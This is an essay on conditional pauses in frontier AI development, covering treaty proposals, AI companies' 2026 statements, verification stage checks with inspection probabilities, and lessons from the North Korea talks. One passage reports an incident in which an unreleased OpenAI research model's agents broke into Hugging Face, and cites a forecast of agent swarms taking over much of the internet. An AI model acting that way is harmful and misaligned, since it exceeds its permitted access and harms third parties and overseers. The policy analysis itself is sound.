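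The conditions are probably not independent, since an alarming discovery would make rivals more willing to stop. But such a discovery would not produce verification equipment that takes years to develop. Having that equipment ready is the one condition governments can bring about by working on it beforehand.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

After reviewing earlier proposals, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in March 2025. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would choose a compute threshold above which developers could train models only under close oversight. An institute or another public body would examine each of these models periodically during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. If it found an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of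 human control, member states would have to ensure that development paused.

Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it needs both the United States and China to be effective. Unlike several earlier proposals, it makes no exception for a joint international laboratory.

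Under this wording, institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause arises only when they determine that it does. For many models there will be no proof either way, and a developer would presumably argue that it could carry on.

The idea grew out of if-then commitments, in which an AI company says what it will do if a model turns out to have a specific dangerous ability. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists recommended these commitments in 2024. The Existential Risk Observatory, the nonprofit where Scholefield and Barten work, extended the idea from companies to states. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) admits that companies' commitments are often vague and poorly justified, but he defends them as first drafts that a company can try out and improve, because a mature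 science of AI risk could easily take decades.

That defence works better for a company than for a treaty. A company that can revise its own commitment can weaken it as well as improve it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In effect, a promise that had depended only on danger now also depended on the company's rivals. A government would be unlikely to rely on treaty terms that a rival government could rewrite alone.

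Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already tried to deal with competition in their 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how it works. Testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work when the models meet defined safety thresholds. A developer that reports a bad result loses less because its competitors have to stop as well.

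This protection is weaker when one country's AI is more advanced than the other's. If an American model fails a test, Chinese developers may not have a similar model to pause until six to eight months later. They could keep working until then, while the American lead shrank. A long pause triggered by danger would therefore tend to hurt the leading state more.

### Judging the danger

Someone has to decide whether a model is too dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the American and British institutes have already tested models together, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those countries are allies and the models were American. For the most sensitive tests, an institute may get access only to models from its own country. An American institute would then have to accept a Chinese institute's results on Chinese models, and vice versa.

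That is a serious weakness in a bargain between rivals. A government that did not want to stop could press its own institute to find the risk acceptable. The treaty also leaves each state to enforce the pause. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, though five organisations together performed similar functions. They suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but counting chips is a more neutral job than declaring a rival's best model unacceptable.

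Test results are also better evidence of safety than of danger. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, but Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model which cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test flags 95% of the dangerous models but also 30% of the safe ones. A model that the test clears would have less than a 1% chance of being dangerous. A flagged model would have only a 26% chance, so about three in four alarms would be false. A government reluctant to act could cite such odds whenever a test flagged a model.

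Righetti proposes starting from the evidence that would persuade a sceptical official and working backwards to a practical test. One example is a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help. If a trial like this cut the share of safe models wrongly flagged from 30% to 2%, a flagged model would have an 84% chance of being dangerous. But trials with people are slow, and each one covers only one kind of danger.

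Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make the developer prove that its model is safe. Other industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a product's risks stay below a set limit. American nuclear regulators aim for less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a reactor's core. To show this with 95% confidence from its operating record alone, an operator would need about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. Nuclear engineers can also use their knowledge of how each part fails. AI developers have neither a long record nor that kind of understanding, and Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can yet provide the full proof they want.

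Governments may wait for an accident before they agree to a pause. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that the public and politicians may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents. These reports could build support for a pause, but waiting for an incident is a poor trigger if the first serious one is already a catastrophe.

### Whether the warning comes early enough

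A trigger has to go off early enough for governments to act on it. Suppose the relevant ability doubles every D months, and governments need L months to get from a failed test to a working pause. The trigger then has to sit below the dangerous level by a factor of

2^(L / D)

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reports that the length of task models can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. Task length is only a crude proxy for danger, but it shows the scale of the problem. Suppose the danger begins when a model can do about 160 hours, or a month, of skilled work.

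| Delay before the pause works | Trigger if ability doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 113 hours | 80 hours |
| 6 months | 57 hours | 20 hours |
| 12 months | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 24 months | 2.5 hours | 2.3 minutes |

According to the essay, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in early 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. The models of spring 2026 were therefore close to the trigger for a one-year delay and past the trigger for a two-year delay. Two years is an optimistic estimate for developing verification hardware that rivals could trust, so if governments wait for the trigger before starting on it, the trigger would have to be set at a level that models have already passed. Governments could shorten the delay by building the equipment and settling the rules first. They could also base a pause on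 inspectors and switched-off chips, which need much less preparation.

The table assumes steady progress and an agreed measure of danger. If AI systems take over more AI research, the doubling time may shorten when governments most need it to stay constant.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and its agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A safety test just before release would also have come too late to catch this, which supports the treaty's demand for tests during development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicts that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but if he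 is even roughly right, the lower rows of the table are out of reach.

### What the AI companies have promised

Anthropic's June essay comes closest to a conditional pause. It describes systems that would let developers confirm that others around the world had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the pause to get ahead. Once developers have those systems, Anthropic would "expect" to slow down or stop for a time if its competitors at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The pause would depend on verification and on what rivals do, but it would not require anyone to find a particular danger. The word "expect" also makes this a prediction, which is weaker than a commitment.

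The essay acknowledges that the condition would be hard to meet. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic also says it will help build the verification systems, which it can do without waiting for anyone else.

An open letter called Pacing the Frontier followed on 28 July. It launched with 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The letter explains that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). It asks only for the ability to slow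 down if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026), whereas Scholefield and colleagues would make pausing a legal duty.

The letter's signatories matter because they run much of the research. Fortune lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The letter warned of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. But none of the signatories promised to stop work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they openly accepted that no company could risk slowing down alone.

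Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unconditionally to the first step. Amodei makes no promise about the other two, and he says that pacing progress does not mean halting training.

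He hopes that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" to make AI systems safer. That is longer than the American lead of six to eight months, and by his reasoning democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Unless they lengthen the lead, for example by tightening export controls, they can get the full year or two only if China slows down too. His plan seems to depend on the third step, which he says the least about.

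In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise has a condition about danger but none about rivals. Anthropic alone would judge whether the condition was met, and Amodei names no test result that would change his mind.

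The June and November statements may not be consistent. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would disappear if China verifiably stopped too, but his other two reasons would remain. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. The June essay discussed only a temporary pause, so both statements could be true, but a Chinese negotiator would still want a written answer.

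Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. According to Scripps News, Amodei called the delay a proactive step and said that no security or safety risk had caused it, though the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) suggests otherwise. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, so Anthropic could delay training without a promise from China and still keep most of that lead, although American competitors could use the time.

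OpenAI has supported pacing but has not offered to pause. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that the company had discussed the need for pacing with the White House and had helped to shape the letter's wording, Axios reports. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. In September, Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, but he did not endorse the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. Support at Google DeepMind has come from senior people, including its head, Demis Hassabis, who backed Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His support does not commit the company to stop under any condition.

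| Statement | What it promises | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | States make sure a model's development pauses | An institute finds an unacceptable risk |
| Coordinated pausing | Developers pause the model and others like it | A model fails a test for dangerous abilities |
| Anthropic, June | It "expects" to slow down or pause for a time | Others near the frontier verifiably do so |
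| Pacing the Frontier, July | No pause, only a request for the tools | Nothing |
| Amodei, September | Anthropic admits outside evaluators | Nothing |
| Altman, September | OpenAI admits outside evaluators | Nothing |
| Amodei, November | Anthropic would stop | It comes to believe safe building is impossible |

Nothing in the table combines all three conditions. The treaty and coordinated pausing specify what kind of finding should start a pause, but a state that joined would still need assurance about its rivals. In its June statement, Anthropic offers to stop alongside rivals but does not say when they should all stop.

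### Waiting for the other side

If two developers each promise to stop if the other does, they keep their promises whether both stop or both carry on forever, because if neither stops, neither has met the other's condition. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause ran into this problem. Felstead recalls that it attracted tens of thousands of signatures but no company paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

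With reliable verification, conditional promises remove the risk of stopping alone and leave a choice between stopping together and racing together. If both sides prefer to stop, they need only a signal to begin, such as a fixed date or an announcement by an agreed third party. If one side would rather race, a signal won't help, but its refusal is evidence of that preference.

The number of parties also matters. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of being willing, the chance that all five are willing is only 33%. With ten developers, it falls to 11%. "At or near the frontier" therefore needs a definition, because a broad one gives many companies a veto and a narrow one leaves out rivals who could catch up.

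A small step without conditions can prompt others to reciprocate, much as Osgood suggested for the Cold War. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators in September, and OpenAI soon matched it. This was easy to match because it did not require either company to give up any of its lead. Even so, thezvi reports that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If American companies find it hard to give access to evaluators they chose themselves, they will find it much harder to give access to Chinese inspectors.

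### Promises that cost nothing

A conditional promise requires nothing of the party making it if the condition never holds. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, accuses Anthropic of making such a promise. He told Outlook Business that the company wants people to discuss an option that it doesn't "actually plan to take", and he thinks its real interest was its stock market debut. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for that debut only days before the June essay, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

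The timing does not settle what Anthropic intends. Talking about a pause might make the company look responsible, but actually pausing would hurt the investors it was trying to attract. Pausing may also become harder once a company has public shareholders. Scripps News reports that Anthropic was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November and about $1.3 trillion soon afterwards. It also reports that the company faces pressure to balance its safety values against Wall Street's expectations.

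A better test is whether a party takes on any burden to help meet its own condition. It could pay for research on verification, let outsiders try out monitoring equipment in its data centres or support a law that would bind it. Anthropic's offer to work on verification and its six-week delay count in its favour, though each is a much smaller sacrifice than a real pause would be. Likewise, if a state says it will stop once verification exists but does nothing to develop it, its rival has good reason to doubt the promise.

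### Who would gain from a pause

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. He accepts that competition between companies is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative predicts a cartel in which large companies can afford the new rules and young ones cannot. It also doubts that the evaluators are independent. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, gets part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

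A compute threshold would partly address the complaint about young companies, because a firm that trains only smaller models would avoid the heaviest duties. Government evaluators would partly address the complaint about independence. Neither change would remove the advantage held by companies that are already ahead when the pause begins.

China has made the international version of this argument. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The plan gives this charge some support, because to a trailing state it looks like a request to stay behind. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI", and his third step would keep export controls in place.

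Anthropic argues that a company or country that pauses alone gives up its lead, and that everyone may be less safe if less careful developers catch up. This is a fair objection to pausing alone, but it doesn't apply to a pause that starts for everyone at once. For that kind of pause, the leading state would have to offer other states something in return for joining. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising incentives. For China, the obvious benefit would be access to chips, which Amodei wants to withhold.

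A treaty triggered by danger alone is better for a trailing state, since the leader would normally reach the threshold first. That might make it easier for China to accept and harder for the United States. Negotiators could compromise by letting the trailing state continue up to a fixed level, which is in effect a training cap.

### Whether competitors may agree to stop

These agreements may be illegal for American companies. The Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they condemn some kinds without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Competitors who agree to stop developing and releasing products are, at least in form, limiting output.

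The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that pauses by itself has made no agreement, so it faces little risk, but it also achieves little. A formal pact between companies carries the most risk. Alaga and Schuett also describe an arrangement in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses. Felstead thinks companies could defend this more easily, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

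A pause needs firm commitments, notice of failed tests, verification and penalties for any company that breaks the pause, but those same features would help a prosecutor prove that an illegal agreement exists. A court could conceivably find an agreement even in public statements, if one company says it will stop when its competitors do and they reply with matching promises.

Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, a society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead accepts that judges might be more sympathetic over AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider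 years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from individual states, which may discourage an agreement that would have survived in court.

He considers a law the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could help by issuing new guidance. Felstead does not want a general exemption, because companies could use one as cover for ordinary collusion. Amodei also accepts that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and needs government support.

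### Ending a pause

Anthropic's June essay says that a credible pause must specify what lifts it and who decides, but does not propose an answer. In coordinated pausing, work resumes after developers have reduced the danger and the models meet safety thresholds. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, an institute would presumably have to be convinced before the pause was lifted. A proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, also reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, would keep the most dangerous development illegal until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

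Weak tests are a problem here too. If a pause can start only with proof of danger and end only with proof of safety, and current tests can provide neither, developers will stay as they are, whether working or paused. A government that expects to be unable to end a pause will be slow to admit that the danger exists. The rules for ending a pause therefore affect how honestly states report the evidence for starting one.

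A pause with a time limit ends without anyone having to decide that a condition has been met. Anthropic's 14-day wait works this way, as would the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested for the law, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Monitors can check a date more easily than they can judge a safety argument. But the time may run out before anyone has fixed the problem, and developers could spend it preparing their next model. A reasonable compromise might be a renewable pause, with a short list of findings due before each renewal. Requiring both governments to agree to each renewal would let either one end the pause by refusing, while requiring both to agree to end it would let either one prolong it, which the leading state might be glad to do.

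A conditional pause can also end because a rival restarts. The promise lapses as soon as its condition fails, so one violation, or one convincing false alarm, could lead everyone to resume training.

### Why a company needs a state behind it

A company can stop its own work, but it cannot make a foreign competitor stop, send inspectors into a Chinese data centre, or offer China relief from export controls. Anthropic also cannot make OpenAI or Meta honour a bargain, so a promise from one American company gives Beijing little evidence of what American developers as a whole will do.

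Amodei argues, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative, that regulation is the most effective way to pace AI because it also covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. According to Common Dreams, the legislation he proposed in November would let the government block unsafe models and would set safety thresholds for developers to meet before they go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go beyond this and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, without waiting for anyone else.

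A law like either of these would deal with the competition problem and bind every American developer, but it would not bind Chinese developers. To bind both, the two governments would need to agree to enforce the same restraint at home and let each other check compliance. Congress could write this condition into the law by ordering American developers to stop once officials certified that China had imposed an equivalent rule and that monitors could verify it. China could pass a matching law, with both taking effect on the same day so that neither government had to go first.

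Alberto reports that President Trump has refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House has since agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The two governments could use it to report that someone had found a danger, but it would not oblige either of them to stop.

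## Checking one stage before the next begins

Before the next concessions in a staged bargain fall due, somebody has to decide whether each state has kept its latest promise. This procedure is called a stage check. It resembles the trigger for a conditional pause, but the parties must repeat it after every stage, and they are judging a rival's honesty instead of a model's danger.

### What the parties have to agree beforehand

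Suppose the trailing state promises to switch off 200,000 chips at ten named data centres for 90 days, after which the leading state will accept a cap on its training runs. Inspectors need an exact claim to check, such as that chips with certain serial numbers drew no power between 1 March and 29 May. If the trailing state promised only to "show restraint", inspectors couldn't test the claim, and two hostile governments would not agree on whether it was true.

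Harack and colleagues call the state that demonstrates its compliance the "Prover" and the state that examines the evidence the "Verifier". When states take turns making concessions, each government fills both roles, so it may soon have to meet the standard it sets for its rival. That should discourage impossible demands, though less so when the two states promise different things.

Inspectors can check what a state has done at ten known data centres much more easily than they can confirm that it has no others. To rule out a secret site, they would have to search the whole country, and a dissatisfied rival could always ask them to search more. The agreement should therefore specify how much searching is enough, for example 20 visits to places the rival chooses.

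The parties also need to list the evidence in advance, including what equipment inspectors may bring and what data they may take away. Harack and colleagues point out that every verification tool is imperfect, so states often have to combine several. The tools may then give conflicting results. If power meters indicate that the chips are off but network recorders pick up traffic, inspectors need to know which reading counts, or what else they may ask for.

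A deadline is useful only if everyone knows what happens when it expires. If an unfinished check counts as a pass, the inspected state can stall until time runs out, and if it counts as a failure, the inspecting state can. A fairer rule would count lost days against whichever state caused the delay, but someone would still have to decide which state was responsible.

### Who decides

Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge of their treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. They would keep it small so that it can change the rules more quickly. But two rivals would have trouble agreeing on a verdict. If a pass requires both votes, either government can delay the next stage indefinitely. If a finding of violation requires both votes, the accused government will vote against it. Disputed cases would probably end in whatever outcome the treaty sets as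 the default for when the council can't agree, so negotiators would largely settle those cases in advance by choosing the default.

An international body could be more neutral. In the same draft, a technical body coordinates the verification, and a government might accept an embarrassing finding from that body's staff more easily than from its rival. The body would still depend on the two governments for access and intelligence, and it could not make either of them carry out the next concession.

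Each state will judge for itself in any case, and Scher and colleagues accept this: their treaty supports independent American and Chinese verification. A government that judges alone can act quickly and use secret intelligence it would never show to a council. But its rival cannot predict what will satisfy it, or tell an honest doubt from an excuse to stop.

The most workable arrangement is probably for the technical body to report by a fixed date whether the exact claim was true, and for each government then to decide whether to continue. A government that refused could choose only from responses agreed beforehand, such as delaying its next concession by 30 days. It could still ignore a favourable report, but it would have to do so openly.

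### When an inspection is wrong

Suppose a state has a 10% chance of hiding a violation during a stage. An inspection catches 70% of violations but raises a false alarm in 5% of stages without one. The table shows the expected results over 1,000 such stages.

| | Inspection passes | Inspection raises an alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden violation | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Honest state | 855 | 45 | 900 |
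| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

A pass lowers the chance of a hidden violation from 10% to 30 in 885, or about 3.4%. An alarm raises it to 70 in 115, or about 61%. About four alarms in ten are therefore false, even though an honest state rarely triggers one. If inspectors check both states in each of five stages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% even if both are honest throughout.

The starting figure of 10% is a matter of opinion. After an alarm, a suspicious government that started at 30% would put the chance of cheating at 86%, while a more trusting one that started at 2% would put it at 22%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same inspection. After a pass, the suspicious government would still put the chance at 12%, which is higher than the table's 10% before any inspection.

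Penalizing a state after every alarm would often punish an honest one, and could destroy a bargain that both sides were keeping. A clarification procedure has to come before any penalty. The inspectors would describe what they had found, the accused state would have a short time to explain it, and a second inspection would test the explanation. Libya's disarmament provides a precedent for a standing forum of this kind. Paula DeSutter, then the American official in charge of verification, recalled in the State Department's *Briefing on North Korea* (2008) that a trilateral group had handled unresolved questions there.

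Repeating the same inspection would be a poor way to clear an honest state. If the second inspection also raised an alarm, the chance of a violation would rise to 96%. If the state passed, the chance would still be 33%, because the inspection misses so many violations. It would take three clean repeats to bring the chance below 5%. If the follow-up instead caught 95% of violations and raised false alarms in only 1% of honest cases, one clean result would bring the chance down to about 7%, and a second alarm would raise it above 99%.

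Clarification also makes cheating somewhat less risky. If a penalty requires two alarms from the ordinary inspection, the chance of catching a violation drops from 70% to 49%. In the earlier numerical example, the largest safe step would fall from about 50 to 35, or to about 48 with the better follow-up. Each state should therefore agree in advance to more intrusive access after an alarm than it allows routinely. These figures assume that the two inspections make independent mistakes. An operator who has fooled a power meter once can probably fool it again, so the follow-up should use a different method.

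### The time a check takes

On Anthropic's estimate that task length doubles every four months, a check lasting six months spans a rise of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 times

A one-month check spans only a 1.2-fold rise. If the doubling time shortened to two months, the six-month check would span an eightfold rise.

These figures describe developers working without limits. If both states keep to their limits, their own models should improve more slowly, and the figures roughly indicate what a cheat or an outsider could gain in the meantime. In six months, the hidden stock of 10,000 H100s from the earlier example could complete 63% of a 10^26 FLOP run. A fixed cap would also loosen by a factor of 3.2 in that time if training efficiency improved tenfold a year.

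Inspectors can avoid some of the delay if meters and cameras record throughout a stage, because they can then start reviewing the evidence on the first day instead of waiting until the stage ends. The delay depends more on whether each stage has to wait for the previous one to be checked. Suppose a bargain has four stages, and each takes two months to carry out and six to check. The parties could finish each check before starting the next stage (in series), or carry on while the checks are under way (in parallel). They could also start each stage after a quick one-month check of the previous one, while the full check continues.

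| Arrangement | Time until the last full check ends | Rise in task length by then | Stages carried out before the first full result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 32 months | 256 times | 1 |
| Quick check first | 17 months | 19 times | 3 |
| Parallel | 14 months | 11 times | 4 |

Checking in series puts at most one stage at risk, but 32 months is far too long at this pace. In the parallel version, a state could carry out its entire side of the bargain before learning that its rival had cheated from the beginning, which largely defeats the purpose of staging. The quick check is a reasonable compromise if it tests what a cheat would find hardest to hide, such as whether a large data centre is switched off. A state could also prepare for its next concession during a check, by installing meters or drafting orders to its developers, and wait for the result before giving anything up.

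Interim limits make it less dangerous to wait for a check to finish. For example, the chips being checked could stay off, and neither state would be allowed to begin a training run above an agreed size. But whichever state prefers these limits has a reason to prolong the check. That would be the leading state under a complete freeze, and the trailing state under a cap at the level of the leader's best models. Negotiators could tighten the limits for both sides every month to make delay steadily less attractive, or have them expire on a fixed date. Expiry is riskier because a state that was cheating would only have to wait for the limits to end.

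### Action for action in North Korea

Six governments tried a bargain of this kind between 2005 and 2008. North Korea, South Korea, the United States, China, Japan and Russia agreed to proceed in phases on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* (2005). North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes, and the others offered energy aid and steps towards normal relations.

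The Americans wanted this order because of their experience with a 1994 agreement. In the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Stephen Hadley* (2008), Hadley explained that North Korea was to receive considerable benefits under that agreement before it began dismantling anything. While American officials were dealing with the plutonium programme they knew about, North Korea was also working on enriching uranium, a separate route to a bomb. Under the new arrangement, it would receive benefits only as it carried out its commitments.

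The six governments agreed on the first phase in February 2007 and the second that October. The official texts are *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* and *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement*, both in "The World and Japan" Database (2007). The governments never settled the details of a third phase, in which, as VOA reported, North Korea was to dismantle the site and give up its weapons.

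| Phase | North Korea's steps | Steps by the others |
|---|---|---|
| First, within 60 days | Shut down and seal the Yongbyon nuclear complex, readmit international inspectors, discuss a list of its programmes | Begin sending 50,000 tons of fuel oil; the United States begins the process of lifting two legal designations |
| Second, by 31 December 2007 | Disable three plants at Yongbyon, provide a "complete and correct" declaration | Bring energy and other aid to the equivalent of a million tons of fuel oil; the United States fulfils its commitments "in parallel" |

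North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July 2007, about three months late. From November, American experts stayed at the site to oversee work to disable the plants. By late June 2008, North Korea had completed eight of 11 agreed steps, according to the State Department's *North Korea* (2008). It had also handed over nearly 19,000 pages of operating records, going back to 1986, for the reactor and the plant that extracted its plutonium.

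The declaration arrived on 26 June, almost six months late. Crail's *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling* reports that it put plutonium production at about 37 kilograms, while an American estimate from 2007 allowed for up to 50. North Korea left the number of its bombs for the third phase. It denied any current uranium enrichment or nuclear exports, and merely acknowledged American concerns about its past activities. Hadley admitted that it had probably been unrealistic to expect a document so convincing that nobody would need to check it. He said the negotiators needed a declaration they could verify over time.

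The six governments had not agreed how to verify North Korea's declaration. On the day North Korea submitted it, President Bush lifted restrictions under the Trading with the Enemy Act and told Congress that he intended to remove the country from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. The removal could take effect 45 days later, on 11 August. The State Department called both concessions largely symbolic because most sanctions would remain. It also announced that the removal would have to wait until the six governments had agreed on a verification protocol and verification had begun. The October 2007 agreement did not include this condition.

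In July, the six governments agreed that inspectors could visit sites, review documents and interview technical staff. According to "The World and Japan" Database (2008), any further measures required all six to agree, and the heads of the delegations would monitor whether everyone kept their promises. North Korea therefore had a veto over how the others checked its declaration, while Washington alone decided whether to deliver the main American concession.

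The date of 11 August passed without a protocol, and North Korea stopped disabling its plants three days later. In KCNA's *North Korea statement on suspending activities to disable nuclear facilities* (2008), the country's foreign ministry protested that no agreement had made verification a condition for leaving the list. It argued that verification belonged to the final phase, when inspectors should also confirm that there were no American nuclear weapons in South Korea. It justified the suspension as "action for action", the principle the Americans used to justify their own steps.

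The June *Statement of the Chair* (NCNK, 2008) mentions an American obligation to remove North Korea from the list and an agreement that the declaration would be "subject to verification", but it does not make one depend on the other. North Korea seems to have had the better argument about the agreed order, but the Americans had the better one about substance, since a promise of a complete and correct declaration is of little use if nobody may test it.

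A visit to Pyongyang in early October seemed to rescue the deal. The State Department's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008) lists agreement on sampling and on access to undeclared sites by mutual consent. Washington removed North Korea from the terrorism list on 11 October, and North Korea resumed the disabling work. But the negotiators had put only part of the agreement in a joint document and left the rest to "certain other understandings". DeSutter told reporters that the list of declared sites was inadequate, that North Korea would have to add whatever inspectors discovered, and that verification would probably take years. In June, the White House had expected to have the verification rules in place within 45 days.

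In November, North Korea denied that it had agreed to sampling. It also complained that fuel deliveries were late, and it slowed the removal of spent fuel rods from the reactor from 30 a day to 15. About 3,000 rods remained, so the work would now take 200 days instead of 100. This was the kind of measured response Schelling recommended, and it left room for the bargain to continue.

The last round of talks ended on 11 December without a protocol. Arms Control Today's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling* quotes Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, as saying that the two sides had agreed on about 80% of it. The rest concerned the scientific procedures that inspectors needed to test the plutonium figure. The United States said fuel shipments would stop, but it had already delivered its own share, and China and Russia said they would continue with theirs. By January 2009, North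 Korea had received about 60% of the promised aid and had completed only eight of the 11 steps. It left the talks that April, after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch, and tested a nuclear bomb the following month.

### What carries over to AI

The parties made most progress where the claim was narrow and the site was known. American experts could watch workers disable a reactor, but they could not establish from a declaration how much plutonium existed or what was happening elsewhere. Under an AI bargain, it would probably be similarly easier to confirm that chips at a named data centre are off than to confirm that a national register is complete.

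According to the Los Angeles Times' *No breakthrough in talks on N. Korea’s nuclear program*, North Korean negotiators were most stubborn about what equipment inspectors could bring in and whether they could take samples out. American and Chinese negotiators would face similar arguments over meters, traffic records and copies of declared work. They would do better to settle these in writing before the first concession.

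The case is a weak guide in other respects. North Korea was trading capability for fuel and recognition, so the talks did not test whether two powerful rivals would take turns restraining themselves. North Korea may also never have intended to surrender its bombs, so a better stage check might only have exposed this sooner. Nuclear material leaves physical traces that inspectors can sample years later, whereas the owner of a data centre can delete the records of a training run unless monitors have already secured them.

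The long argument over verification was also less dangerous than it would be for AI. The State Department said that the steps at Yongbyon had halted North Korea's ability to produce more plutonium for weapons, so the shutdown temporarily limited the part of the programme that inspectors could see, though not any secret enrichment. Switching off chips could provide a similar limit during a dispute between the United States and China, but hidden chips would keep running, and six months of undisturbed work could matter far more for AI.

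## Undoing a stage

When a stage check fails or a government changes its mind, each state will want to take back what it has given up. Some steps are easy to reverse, but others are permanent.

| Step | What the state can recover | What it loses for good |
|---|---|---|
| Capping or pausing training | The freedom to train, at once | The months that have passed |
| Switching chips off | The chips, within hours or days | The work they would have done |
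| Putting chips in storage | The chips, once it reinstalls them | Some of their value, as newer chips overtake them |
| Destroying chips | Nothing, until it makes or buys more | The money and time that replacing them takes |
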